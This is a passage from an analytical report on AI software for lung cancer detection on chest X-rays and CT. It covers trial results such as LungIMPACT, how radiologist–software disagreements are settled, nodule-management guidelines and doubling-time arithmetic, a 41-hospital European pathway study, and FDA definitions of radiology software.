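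The Moscow results need caution. Some of the reviewers ran that study, and it was the only large one under real working conditions. The review's table lists 45% of these preventive X-rays as abnormal, but its introduction gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The software also raised no false alarms on 315,201 normal X-rays. One possible explanation is that the analysis counted as abnormal every X-ray that the software held back. If so, the perfect specificity is meaningless, although the 290 misses may still be informative.

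Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice. That seems too strong, because only three of the 11 studies used samples with a realistic share of abnormal X-rays.

### The case for and against leaving out the radiologist

The shortage of radiologists is the strongest reason to let software report normal X-rays. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* reports a UK shortfall of 30%, which is projected to reach 40% by 2028. About 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. A cancer on one of them may grow while radiologists read normal images. Software can sort images within minutes at any hour.

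Supporters also point out that radiologists miss cancers. This is a good argument for using software, but a weaker one for using it alone, because doctors can see some of the cancers that software misses, as in Kawasaki and Sheffield. Nobody would catch these cancers if the software reported the X-rays as normal and they went straight back to the patient's doctor without a radiologist reading them.

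The argument from high negative predictive values is the weakest of the three. The software in the Indian study missed a third of the abnormal X-rays and still had a negative predictive value of 99.9%, because only 0.3% of the X-rays were abnormal. Among the Danish patients, ChestLink missed less than 1% of the abnormal X-rays, but its value was only 92.3%. A hospital that compared the two by this measure would choose the wrong program. It would need the sensitivity for lung cancer, which the table doesn't include.

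High sensitivity also limits how much reading the AI saves radiologists. *Autonomous reporting* cites studies with sensitivities above 99% but specificities of only 28–67%. Radiologists would still have to read between a third and nearly three-quarters of the normal X-rays, as well as all the abnormal ones the AI flags.

The saving also depends on what counts as normal. An old healed fracture is abnormal but may not matter to the patient. Danish researchers therefore tested whether software could clear "unremarkable" X-rays, which show nothing clinically significant (RSNA). This broader definition lets the software clear more images, but it also relies on the software to distinguish abnormalities that matter from those that don't.

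The remaining X-rays would be harder work. Radiologists who see mostly abnormal images may tire or lose their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees would get less practice in recognising it. The department could give both groups a random share of the X-rays the software has cleared, which would also help it monitor the software, but each X-ray added back would reduce the time saved.

Patients may object too. In a survey cited by *Autonomous reporting*, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported AI that works on its own.

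A normal X-ray is also less reassuring for some patients than for others. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks clear. A radiologist who reads the request can recommend one, but software that analyses only the image lacks the information to do so. Autonomous reporting is therefore easier to defend for routine check-ups of people without symptoms, as in Kaunas, than for patients whose doctor already suspects cancer.

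## Settling disagreements between radiologist and software

A radiologist and a program often reach different conclusions about the same X-ray, and someone has to decide whether the patient needs a CT scan. The LungIMPACT trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in March 2026, probably produced the largest reviewed set of such disagreements. Woznitza and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether patients reach a CT scan and a diagnosis sooner if software moves abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue.

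### Faster reports, but no faster diagnosis

Five NHS hospital trusts in England took part in the trial between July 2023 and December 2024. The analysis covers 93,326 X-rays of 86,945 adults, all requested by family doctors. qXR, the program that the Glasgow team recalibrated, analysed every X-ray, and the person writing the report could see its marks throughout. On randomly chosen days, it also flagged abnormal X-rays in the worklist so that staff could report them first. The trial therefore compared two reading orders rather than reading with and without the software.

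The NHS Cancer Programme commissioned and funded the work, according to *AI project sites go live to accelerate the diagnosis of lung cancer*, an announcement from qXR's maker, Qure.ai. An independent statistician did the analysis.

| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
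| To the start of treatment | 73 days | 76 days |

Reports came 13 hours sooner, but the two-day difference in time to diagnosis could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so a benefit of about a week is still possible. The median time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes scans that people without cancer had months later for other reasons.

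Nick Woznitza said in a press release from University College London Hospitals (UCLH, 2026) that "the bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." The NHS wants patients with a suspicious X-ray to have a CT scan within 72 hours, but only 477 of the trial's 13,347 CT scans took place that soon after the X-ray. In an earlier, smaller trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for same-day CT. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days, but that trial included only 49 cancers.

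### Who called the X-ray abnormal

In the trial, 558 people were diagnosed with lung cancer. Woznitza and colleagues grouped them by whether the report and the software each classified the X-ray as abnormal. Radiographers trained to interpret images, known as reporting radiographers, wrote some of the reports, but the table groups these with the radiologists' reports.

| Called abnormal by | Cancers | Median days to CT | Median days to diagnosis |
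|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 450 | 8 | 38 |
| Software only | 53 | 46 | 106 |
| Radiologist only | 22 | 15 | 50 |
| Neither | 33 | 72 | 177 |

The radiologists flagged 472 of the 558 X-rays as abnormal (85%), and the software flagged 503 (90%). At least one of the two flagged 525 (94%).

Radiologists in the trial already had the software's results when they reported those 53 X-rays as normal, so adding software to the reading didn't help these patients. Radiologists may have noticed some of the 472 only because the software marked them, and the trial can't show how many they would have found unaided.

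"Abnormal" also covers much more than cancer. A patient whose X-ray showed an enlarged heart but not their tumour would count as a success for both the radiologist and the software. The figure of 503 doesn't reflect false alarms either, since a program that called every X-ray abnormal would have scored 558.

Patients waited a median of 50 days when only the radiologist had called the X-ray abnormal and 106 days when only the software had. A likely reason is that family doctors act on the report, so a software flag that the report doesn't mention leads to no follow-up. But the cancers in the software-only group may also have been fainter, so acting on every flag would not necessarily have saved those patients 56 days. Autonomous reporting would miss cancers like the 22 whose X-rays only radiologists called abnormal.

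### What the reviewers decided

The team compared the software's findings with the report's, one by one. Because qXR looks for 29 kinds of abnormality, a report that correctly described a tumour still counted as a disagreement if only the software flagged an enlarged heart. By this strict test, the software and the report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays (30%).

Experienced chest radiologists or reporting radiographers at each trust reviewed 26,505 of the disagreements. They skipped the other 1,756 because the team had limited the number of reviews for findings unlikely to be cancer, such as heart size.

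| Reviewer's conclusion | X-rays | Later lung cancers | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected lung cancer | 672 | 232 | 35% |
| Nodule that needs a CT scan | 559 | 52 | 9% |
| Something else that needs action | 3,763 | 37 | 1% |
| Nothing that needs action | 21,511 | 57 | 0.3% |

The reviewers found nothing to act on in 81% of the X-rays and actionable findings in 4,994. The paper's abstract gives 6,750 cases with actionable findings because it also counts 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

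The reviewers separated the patients well. Those in the last row had less than half the trial's overall cancer rate of 0.6%, and scanning all of them would have taken about 380 CT scans for each cancer found. Still, 57 people had cancer even though an expert had seen nothing to act on.

The 28,261 X-rays with a disagreement included 387 cancers. In at most 75 of these (the 53 and the 22), either the radiologist or the software called the X-ray normal. In the other 312 or more, both called it abnormal but differed over a detail, so the 232 cancers in the first row are not a count of patients whom the review rescued. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite errors by the person who wrote the report, and they have not yet fully counted the cases in which the software was right.

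### Cancers behind rejected nodule flags

The trial also assessed the software on each type of finding, using the reviewers' judgement as the reference standard. The table shows three findings that can point to lung cancer, and the numbers in brackets are patients later diagnosed with the disease. The mediastinum is the space between the lungs that contains the heart, windpipe and large vessels.

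| Finding | Flag confirmed | Flag rejected | Present but not flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 1,306 (65) | 5,783 (150) | 343 (20) | 0.79 |
| Hilar enlargement | 186 (13) | 2,997 (24) | 169 (33) | 0.52 |
| Mediastinal widening | 73 (2) | 667 (3) | 182 (17) | 0.29 |

These sensitivities don't apply to all the X-rays in the trial, because the table leaves out the 65,065 on which the software and the report agreed about everything. If those X-rays included another 1,000 nodules that both had found, the sensitivity for nodules would be 87%, but any nodules that both had missed would lower it. Specificity across the whole trial is easier to estimate. For nodules, it would be about 94% if the reports that agreed with the software were right, compared with 78% in the disputed set.

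Reviewers could reject a nodule flag and still want the patient followed up, because they judged each label separately. For a large tumour, they could reject "nodule" and accept "opacity", a general term for a pale area. There were 150 cancers among patients with a rejected nodule flag, equal to 2.6% of those flags and about four times the trial's average cancer rate. Only 57 cancers followed a review that found nothing to act on, and another nine apparently belonged to patients whose X-rays nobody reviewed. If the trial counted cancers the same way throughout, at least 84 of the 150 patients had something on the X-ray that the reviewer wanted followed up.

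In some of the remaining cases, the software may have marked a rib while the tumour was elsewhere or invisible. In others, the tumour may have grown after the X-ray, since the trial followed some patients for nearly two years. Some of the reviewers may also have been wrong.

The pattern is different for the hilum. Among patients whose hilar flag the radiologist rejected, only 0.8% had lung cancer, little more than average. But when the radiologist saw an enlarged hilum that the software had not flagged, 33 of 169 patients (20%) had cancer. A radiologist who sees an enlarged hilum should therefore keep it in the report even if the software marks nothing there.

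### Disagreements on CT

Disagreements are much more common on CT. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared the software's results with radiologists' reports for 650 consecutive scans from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The 18 chest radiologists who wrote the reports had the software's results available. The software and the report agreed completely on 104 scans. On another 206, they differed only over nodules or details that the researchers considered too minor to affect care.

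The other 340 scans involved nodules that the team called actionable.

| What they disagreed about | Scans |
|---|---|
| Whether there was a nodule | 180 |
| Its size | 70 |
| Which lobe it was in | 50 |
| Whether it was solid, part-solid or hazy | 40 |

A chest radiologist with 21 years' experience then reviewed all 546 scans with a disagreement and found an error in the original report for only two. That would mean the software was wrong on the other 544, but the comparison was unfair because the adjudicator knew which answers came from the software, and no biopsy or follow-up scan was used to check the answers. The team's examples of actionable nodules also include some of 2 and 4 mm, although its definition generally starts at 6 mm, so some of the 340 disagreements may have been trivial.

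The study still helps a department see which disagreements it would have to settle. A disagreement about which lobe contains the nodule takes seconds to resolve and needs no further test, but it matters because the radiologist who reads next year's scan might look in the wrong place. A disagreement about size matters mainly when the two measurements fall on opposite sides of a threshold for follow-up.

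When the radiologist and the software disagree, neither should be assumed to be right. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, the Yamanashi study, the more experienced reader had about 70% lower odds of finding a nodule if it lay beside a blood vessel. A software mark next to a vessel is therefore worth following through several slices before the radiologist dismisses it as part of the vessel. But most marks in that study were false, since only 37% of one product's marks and 26% of the other's were on nodules that the study counted.

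### Missed cancers in Cleveland

Researchers at University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center collected chest X-rays on which the original reader had reported no nodule but whose patients later had a confirmed lung cancer. They then ran qXR-LN, a version of Qure.ai's software that the FDA has cleared for finding nodules, and it flagged 26.7% of the cases.

Qure.ai publicised the result in April 2026 in a release titled *FDA-cleared chest x-ray AI shows great promise in missed lung cancer detection* (2026). A day later, Imaging Technology News (2026) printed almost the same text, including praise from the company's chief medical officer. Neither includes the number of patients, but the percentages are consistent with the software flagging four out of 15. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 52%.

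The release also describes 46.6% of the "detected nodules" as stage I cancers. No fraction of four nodules gives that percentage, but seven of 15 matches it, so the breakdown probably covers all 15 missed cancers and not just the four the software found.

If there were 15 missed cancers in total, the software flagged four and left 11 unmarked. The cases came from a collection used to teach residents, so they may not be typical of missed cancers. The release gives no false-alarm rate, and the study didn't test whether a radiologist would have believed the four flags. In LungIMPACT, 53 people with cancer had an X-ray that the software called abnormal and the radiologist did not.

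A much larger study at the same hospital could answer some of these questions. Radiologists in that study judge whether they agree with the software's result on each image. Tundra Space's copy of the trial registry entry, *Performance Estimation of Triaging Artificial Intelligence Based Computer-Aided Detection Algorithm*, lists an enrolment of 45,991 and a completion date of April 2026.

### Who decides

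Nobody has tested a complete procedure for settling disagreements, but these results suggest how one could work. The radiologist who writes the report can settle most disagreements immediately by looking at the marked spot. Staff in LungIMPACT said they could dismiss most false flags quickly. The department needs a second reader when the radiologist rejects a nodule flag but can't say what harmless structure caused it, or when a later comparison finds a flag that the report ignored.

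The second reader should have experience with chest images and should not have written the report. Not telling this person whether the radiologist or the software flagged the disputed spot would help, because the adjudicator in Boston may have trusted a colleague's reading more than the software's. In Yamanashi, two radiologists discussed any differences until they agreed. That is reasonable for a study but would take a lot of radiologists' time in routine practice, so a department could reserve a third opinion for cases where the first two readers still disagree.

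Small hospitals could send disputed images to an outside panel. Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, describes such an arrangement at 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. Local radiologists reviewed the X-rays, and an external panel also reviewed the flagged ones.

Of 494,688 X-rays, the hospitals selected 4,288 (0.9%) for follow-up and found 209 previously undiagnosed cancers, or about one for every 21 patients followed up. Daniel Kvak, chief technology officer of the software company Carebot, reported the results. They show that a panel can work on this scale while sending few people for tests, but not how many of the cancers the local radiologists would have reported without it, or how many cancers the panel dismissed.

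### When to compare images and when to scan

Earlier images are the first thing to check, because they can settle a disagreement without another test. If a spot has looked the same for several years, the radiologist can usually reject the software's flag. A new or growing spot needs a CT scan, whether the radiologist or the software found it. The earlier image has to show the same part of the lung clearly. If the heart covered that part, the spot may have been there without being visible.

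| Disagreement on an X-ray | Next step |
|---|---|
| The radiologist suspects cancer and the software marks nothing | CT scan |
| The software marks a nodule and the radiologist can identify a harmless cause | Reject the flag and record the cause |
| The software marks a nodule and the radiologist can't explain the mark | Earlier images, then a second reader, then CT if nobody can explain it |
| The software labels a shadow as infection and the radiologist thinks it could be cancer | CT, or a repeat X-ray after treatment if infection is much more likely |
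| The software flags only an enlarged heart and the radiologist disagrees | No second reader for suspected cancer |

A repeat X-ray is useful if it tests a particular explanation, for instance by using nipple markers to check whether an apparent nodule is a nipple shadow. Otherwise, another frontal image may leave the radiologist and software still disagreeing.

Sending every flagged patient straight to CT would mean too many scans. Reviewers in the LungIMPACT trial rejected 5,783 nodule flags, or 62 per 1,000 X-rays. UCLH's press release proposes that a software flag should automatically trigger a CT booking, a clinical review and a specialist referral before the patient leaves. The paper suggests that a person should look at the flagged X-ray immediately, with the tests following only if that person confirms the finding, which fits the results much better.

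If two careful measurements of a nodule on CT lead to different follow-up dates, the earlier date is safer because the likely downside is one scan a few months early.

### What to record

A useful record includes the location and label of the software's mark, the software version, the radiologist's decision and the reason for it. It also includes the earlier image used for comparison and the name of anyone who gave a second opinion. The next reader can check the decision from a note such as "End of the left first rib, unchanged since 2022", but not from "AI output reviewed".

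The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025), a British guideline, warns that lists of irrelevant negative observations can lead to unnecessary tests. A department could therefore log easily explained false marks separately and mention a rejected flag in the patient's report only if it needed a second reader. The standards also call for reports to explain uncertainty, recommend specific next steps and note when a missing earlier image might affect the conclusion. They give "Clinical correlation advised" as an example of a phrase to avoid.

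Sometimes the software's output arrives after the radiologist has finished. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft, says the radiologist may want to review the images and amend the report. It adds that the radiologist should reassess the images independently because of anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. If someone has already opened the report, the 2025 standards require the department to document the change and notify the people who rely on it. According to the draft, marks that the viewer can switch off are preferable to marks burned permanently into a copy of the image. Removable marks would let a second reader start with the plain X-ray.

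### When to reopen a rejected flag

A rejected nodule flag is worth reviewing again if the patient has no earlier image for comparison, is at high risk, or has a persistent, unexplained cough or other symptom. This review needs to happen soon. Three-quarters of the 53 patients in LungIMPACT's software-only group waited more than 52 days for a diagnosis, so a review within a week or two could have led to earlier diagnoses for many of them if the tumour was visible.

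Reviewing disagreements is manageable if the department is selective. At a minute per X-ray, reviewing all 28,261 disagreements in LungIMPACT would take about 470 hours. Reviewing only the 5,783 rejected nodule flags would take about 96 hours, spread over five trusts and nearly 18 months.

A new X-ray is another reason to revisit a disagreement. If the software marks the same place again and nobody has explained the first mark, a CT scan is reasonable even if the shadow is still faint. A repeated mark means much less if the radiologist has already traced the first one to the end of a rib, because the software may well mark that rib every time.

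## From a confirmed finding to a diagnosis

After the radiologist confirms a finding, the patient usually needs several more tests before anyone can say whether it is cancer. Each test can overturn an earlier conclusion, including the radiologist's.

| Step | What it can overturn | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| CT after an X-ray | The finding itself, if the shadow turns out to be bone or an old scar | Whether a real nodule is cancer |
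| Repeat CT | The suspicion, if the nodule shrinks or disappears | Slow cancers, which can look stable for a year or more |
| PET-CT | The treatment plan, if it shows that a cancer has spread | Infections that look active, and small or hazy cancers that don't |
| Specialists' meeting | The next test or treatment, if the patient is too frail to benefit | The diagnosis, until there is tissue |
| Biopsy | The suspicion, if the sample shows a specific benign disease | Cancers that the needle missed |
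| Pathology after surgery | Any earlier diagnosis, including the biopsy's | Very little, but the patient has already had the operation |

The repeat scan settled most of the uncertain cases in the Stockholm screening study by Grundberg and colleagues. Of 148 women rescanned for a nodule between 6 and 8 mm, 99 needed no further follow-up, 41 stayed under observation, and eight were referred for further tests because their nodule had grown to at least 8 mm. Another 55 women had been referred straight after their first scan, for a total of 63. Doctors performed a biopsy or another invasive test on 23 of them, and 15 had a lung cancer diagnosis by April 2025.

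These steps only work if someone books them. In the European pilot of nodule software that McNulty describes, the hospitals ran a follow-up clinic where staff called navigators tracked each patient.

### How guidelines turn size and density into an action

The main guidelines cover different patients. The Fleischner Society's rules are for nodules found by chance, Lung-RADS and the 2025 European criteria are for screening, and the British Thoracic Society's guideline covers both. They also differ in how nodules should be measured. According to *The TSANZ Practical Guide for Clinicians*, from Australia and New Zealand, the Fleischner method averages a nodule's length and width and leaves out any spikes. The preferred measure in the British and European rules is volume, calculated by software.

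A solid, egg-shaped nodule 9 mm long and 6 mm wide and deep has an average diameter of 7.5 mm. Its volume is about 170 cubic millimetres, the same as that of a ball 6.9 mm across.

| Rules | Measurement used | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fleischner | 7.5 mm | CT in 6–12 months |
| Lung-RADS | 7.5 mm | Category 3, CT in 6 months |
| British | 170 mm³ | CT in 3 months |
| European 2025 | 170 mm³ | CT in 6 months, or 3 if it looks suspicious |
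| Stockholm study | 9 mm (longest diameter) | Referral for tests now |

The Stockholm team adapted the Fleischner thresholds but applied them to the longest diameter, so its rule is the strictest for this nodule. A radiologist who copies a diameter from the software into a report therefore needs to know which diameter it is.

The European criteria, set out by Snoeckx and colleagues, combine a nodule's size with its appearance. For a solid nodule on a first screening scan, they work as follows.

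| Volume (approximate diameter) | No suspicious features | Suspicious features |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 mm³ (under 6 mm) | CT in 12 months | CT in 6 months |
| 100–249 mm³ (6–8 mm) | CT in 6 months | CT in 3 months |
| 250–499 mm³ (8–10 mm) | CT in 3 months | Diagnostic tests |
| 500 mm³ or more (10 mm or more) | Diagnostic tests | Diagnostic tests |

Suspicious features of a nodule include a spiky edge, small air bubbles and pulling on the nearby pleura. Lung-RADS also lets the radiologist upgrade a nodule to category 4X based on its appearance, but Snoeckx and colleagues note that readers agree only moderately on which nodules belong there.

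For part-solid nodules, only the solid part counts towards the size, because it is the most likely to be invasive cancer. If that part is 10 mm or more but nothing else looks suspicious, the patient has another scan after one month, since infection often looks the same. For a purely hazy nodule under 3 cm with no suspicious features, the next scan can wait a year.

The waiting times are calculated from how much a cancer could grow before the next scan. Prokop, Schaefer-Prokop and colleagues (2025), in *Aggressiveness-guided nodule management for lung cancer screening in Europe*, explain that the aim is to stop a tumour under 1 cm from reaching 2 cm, where the risk of spread is higher. A nodule just under 500 cubic millimetres would have to double in volume every 30 days to reach 2 cm in three months. None of the adenocarcinomas in a Korean study they cite grew that fast.

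### A nodule that grows from 6.0 to 7.5 mm

Doctors describe growth by the volume doubling time, the number of days a nodule would take to double in volume if it kept growing at the same rate:

doubling time = days between scans × ln 2 ÷ ln (second volume ÷ first volume)

Suppose software measures a round nodule at 6.0 mm across and, 90 days later, at 7.5 mm. The volume has risen from 113 to 221 cubic millimetres, a ratio of 1.95. The doubling time is 90 × 0.693 ÷ 0.669, or about 93 days.

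Suppose the software included a piece of blood vessel in the second outline, and the nodule was really 7.0 mm across. The true volume is then 180 cubic millimetres, the ratio is 1.59, and the doubling time is about 135 days. This error is easy to make, because a piece of vessel 3 mm wide and 6 mm long has a volume of about 42 cubic millimetres, enough to account for the whole difference.

Under the European criteria, this mistake alone would not change the patient's care. A solid nodule needs diagnostic tests if its doubling time is under 250 days after three months, 400 days after six months or 500 days after a year or more. Both 93 and 135 days are well below the 250-day cutoff.

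But the first outline can be wrong too. If the software had drawn it slightly too small, and the nodule was really 6.5 mm across at the start, growth to 7.0 mm would give a doubling time of about 281 days. The patient would then need another scan in six months rather than a biopsy. The radiologist therefore has to check the outlines on both scans, slice by slice, and correct any that include a vessel or leave out part of the nodule. In *Clinical symptoms and prognosis of patients with pulmonary nodules*, two radiologists did this for every nodule, and the team calculated a doubling time only if the volume had grown by at least 25%.

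An incomplete outline can make an unchanged nodule appear to grow. Snoeckx and colleagues cite an experiment in which patients had two scans in a row, getting off the table in between. Almost all the differences between the two measured volumes were within about 12% if the software had outlined the whole nodule, but ranged up to about 30% if it had not. Over 90 days, a false increase of 12% gives a doubling time of 550 days, well above the cutoff, but a false increase of 30% gives 238 days, so the patient would have tests for a nodule that had not grown. The experiment included only 20 patients, and its software was older, so the margins may be smaller now.

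Prokop and colleagues lowered the doubling-time cutoff for short intervals because of this measurement error, but the lower cutoff lets slower-growing cancers pass the first check. In the Korean study, malignant solid nodules had a median doubling time of 248 days, so about half would stay under observation after three months. Later scans, which have higher cutoffs, are meant to catch these.

### When the software's outline can't be used

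Prokop and colleagues treat a software measurement as failed if the outlined volume is wrong by more than about 20% and nobody can correct it. The vessel in the example made the volume 23% too large, so that outline would fail unless the radiologist fixed it. The fallback is to measure the nodule by hand in three directions on both the old and the new scan, and average the results for each scan.

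Measuring a nodule by hand is much less precise than measuring its volume with software. Prokop and colleagues put the margin of error at 0.6 mm for the average of three hand measurements, compared with 0.2–0.3 mm for a diameter calculated from a well-measured volume. A nodule measured by hand counts as growing only if its diameter increases by more than 1.5 mm. Growth from 6.0 to 7.5 mm falls just short of this, so the patient would have another scan, whereas the same growth measured by volume would lead to tests. It is therefore usually better to correct a poor software outline than to measure by hand.

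Doubling times are also a poor guide for hazy nodules. *Dominant trajectory as a longitudinal framework for multiple ground-glass nodules* cites a study in which growing, purely hazy nodules had a median doubling time of 1,832 days, about five years. The paper warns that a long doubling time shouldn't overrule clear growth in the solid part of a nodule.

### Different programs, different growth rates

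Commercial programs can disagree about a nodule's growth enough to change the patient's treatment. *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* compared three of them and sorted the doubling times by the British thresholds. In the study's summary, a doubling time of 400 days or less points to treatment, 400–600 days to biopsy, and more than 600 days to ending surveillance.

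| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules with a doubling time | 29 | 31 | 33 |
| Median doubling time | 329 days | 1,106 days | 381 days |
| 400 days or less | 17 | 7 | 18 |
| 400–600 days | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| More than 600 days | 5 | 23 | 12 |

A hospital using the second program could have ended surveillance for about three-quarters of these nodules, compared with about a sixth using the first. The difference is large enough to matter, though some of it may have other causes, because the programs didn't all measure the same set of nodules and the average time between scans ranged from 103 to 133 days.

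Snoeckx and colleagues recommend using the same program for all of a patient's scans. After a major update, or if the patient moves to a hospital with different software, the radiologist should measure the old scan again with the new program. Otherwise, a difference between the programs could look like growth or hide it.

Even a correct doubling time is weaker evidence about cancer than the thresholds suggest. *Rationale for the Nodule Management Protocol*, which explains the rules of Australia's screening programme, cites results from NELSON, a large Dutch-Belgian screening trial. Among growing nodules of 100–300 cubic millimetres, the probability of cancer was 9.9% if the doubling time was 400 days or less, 4% if it was 400–600 days and 0.8% if it was longer. About nine in ten nodules in the fastest-growing group were therefore benign, which makes fast growth a good reason for more tests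 but a weak reason for treatment.

### PET, the specialists' meeting and biopsy

A PET-CT scan shows where the body takes up a radioactive form of sugar. Most growing cancers take up a lot of it, but so does inflamed tissue. The result therefore changes the probability of cancer but doesn't settle the diagnosis. The British Thoracic Society offers risk calculators based on CT, PET-CT or doubling time.

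The specialists at the meeting weigh that probability against the patient's health. Under the European criteria, they also discuss any slow-growing solid nodule that has gained more than 5 mm in diameter since the first scan. A slow-growing tumour may threaten a healthy 60-year-old but never harm someone with severe heart disease, so the same images can lead to surgery for one patient and more scans for the other.

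The chance of cancer after a negative biopsy depends on how likely cancer was beforehand. Suppose a needle biopsy detects 90% of cancers and never produces a false alarm. Among 100 patients with a 90% probability of cancer, it would miss nine of the 90 cancers, and the ten patients without cancer would also test negative. A patient with a negative result would therefore still have a 47% chance of cancer (9 of 19). If the probability beforehand were only 20%, the chance after a negative result would be about 2%. This is why doctors who strongly suspect cancer often repeat the biopsy or operate after a negative result.

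Operating can also be a mistake. One woman in Stockholm had a needle biopsy and a bronchoscopy (an examination of the airways with a thin camera), and both were inconclusive. Surgeons removed a lobe of her lung, and the pathologist found only scar tissue.

### Treatment without a biopsy

Doctors sometimes treat a suspected lung cancer without a biopsy because cancer is very likely and a biopsy would be dangerous. For example, the needle can make the lung collapse, which is a serious risk for someone with severe emphysema. Under *British Thoracic Society guidelines for the investigation and management of pulmonary nodules* (Callister and Malhotra, 2015), British doctors can consider surgery or non-surgical treatment without a tissue diagnosis if the estimated probability of cancer is above 70% after a PET-CT scan. At exactly 70%, three in ten people treated would not have cancer, although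 many patients are well above the threshold.

After surgery, a pathologist examines the tissue and can still correct the diagnosis. The main alternative, stereotactic radiotherapy, aims high doses at the tumour from many directions and leaves it in the body. If a patient has radiotherapy without a biopsy, doctors decide to treat based on the scans and the patient's history, and they may never find out if the nodule was a scar or an old infection. An error in the software's outline therefore matters more for these patients than for those who will have a biopsy.

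### Nearly half a million X-rays in 41 hospitals

The study from four central and eastern European countries, in which an external panel reviewed the flagged X-rays, is the largest to follow software findings through to a diagnosis. Daniel Kvak presented it at the European Society for Medical Oncology's 2026 congress on AI and digital oncology. According to Cipriano, software analysed routine chest X-rays between January 2025 and August 2026, including X-rays taken for injuries or any other reason. Patients with suspicious findings went on to have CT, PET, bronchoscopy or biopsy, and the CT scan was done within 29 days of the X-ray.

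| Step | Number | Per 1,000 X-rays | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays analysed | 494,688 | 1,000 | |
| Selected for follow-up | 4,288 | 8.7 | 0.9% |
| New malignancies | 209 | 0.42 | 4.9% |

These totals don't show how many X-rays the software flagged before people made their selection. The 4.9% therefore describes the software, the radiologists and the panel together. The software's own flags could have been far less accurate.

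The best argument for this approach is that it reaches people whom screening leaves out. Of the 189 patients with enough data, 45.5% were younger than 55 or older than 75, outside the age limits of the Czech screening programme. But this figure combines younger and older patients, and finding a cancer early is more likely to add years of life for a 50-year-old than for an 85-year-old.

The evidence that the pathway finds cancers earlier is weaker. Among patients newly diagnosed with lung cancer, 44.1% were at stages 1 to 3, compared with 29.3% of patients with known or previously treated lung cancer. The second group is a poor comparison because many may have been X-rayed after their cancer had spread or returned. A fair test would compare the new cancers with those found in similar hospitals without the software. More than half of the newly diagnosed patients were apparently at stage 4.

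Kvak's employer, Carebot, sells chest X-ray software, and the study presumably used its product. AuntMinnieEurope's *Synektik, Carebot collaborate on lung disease platform* reports that Carebot and another company are developing a joint system they hope to offer to every medical facility in Poland, one of the four countries in the study. Carebot therefore has a commercial interest in the results. This is a reason for independent researchers to check how the hospitals selected and counted the 209 diagnoses, though it doesn't make the diagnoses doubtful.

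The study had no group of patients whose X-rays went through the usual process without software, so it can't show how many of the 209 people would have been diagnosed anyway.

The study also can't show how many cancers the pathway missed, because it followed up only the selected examinations. If one in 1,000 of the X-rays came from someone with an undiagnosed lung cancer, there would have been about 495 cancers, and the pathway would have found 42% of them. The real percentage could be much higher or lower. Researchers could estimate it by checking the other 490,400 X-rays against national cancer registries a year or two later.

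The harm from follow-up is also unknown. The 4,079 selected examinations that didn't lead to a new cancer diagnosis would have led to CT scans for many people and biopsies for some. To weigh the harm against the 209 diagnoses, the hospitals would need to count the biopsies and operations for benign disease, the complications, and the patients who never completed their tests.

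## Who must sign the report and who answers for errors

When a cancer is missed on an image that software has analysed, a court may ask who was supposed to check. The duty to check comes from four sources, which apply to different people. A product's authorised use limits the purposes its maker can sell it for. Device and AI laws bind makers and sometimes hospitals. Professional standards set out what radiologists expect of each other. Negligence law applies afterwards, when a court decides whether a doctor took enough care.

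### What the FDA allows software to do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) groups radiology software by its purpose. The table quotes the definitions from the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, including the one in *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* (2026).

| Type of software | What it does | What the definition leaves to people |
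|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks places that may be abnormal | "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist" |
| Diagnosis | Rates how suspicious a lesion is | "Diagnostic and patient management decisions are made by the clinical user" |
| Detection and diagnosis | Does both | "not intended as a replacement for a complete clinician's review" |
| Triage | Alerts doctors to urgent images without marking them | "does not remove cases from a reading queue" |

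Software that cleared normal X-rays without a reader would fit none of these definitions, so its maker would need another route to the US market. But only the definition of detection software mentions a radiologist, so for the other types, the person who decides could be a lung specialist or an emergency doctor.

Makers of detection or diagnosis software must show that it improves readers' performance, and makers of triage software must show that it sorts images effectively. None of the four rules requires separate results for the images where the software is wrong. A product could therefore meet the requirement with good average results even if readers follow many of its mistakes.

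### The small print of a cleared product

The FDA (2023) cleared VisiRad XR, a chest X-ray tool from Imidex, only to mark possible nodules and masses of 6 to 60 mm in outpatients and emergency patients over 21. The intended-use statement describes it as "an aid only after the physician has performed an initial interpretation" and excludes its use for triage or diagnosis. If the software finds nothing, it displays "No Nodules/Masses Found". This message is similar to the "Normal" label that misled radiologists in Rhode Island, although radiologists using VisiRad XR should already have formed an opinion when they see it.

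Imidex tested the product with 24 radiologists, 12 at each of two sites, who read 300 X-rays per site. They read each X-ray first without the software and then immediately again with its marks. The area under the curve rose by 0.027, a statistically significant gain that met the study's main goal. Sensitivity rose by 7.6 percentage points, but specificity fell by 8.6 points. If 5% of 1,000 X-rays showed a nodule or mass, those changes would mean about four more correct findings and 82 more false alarms. FDA clearance is therefore not enough to decide whether a department should use the product.

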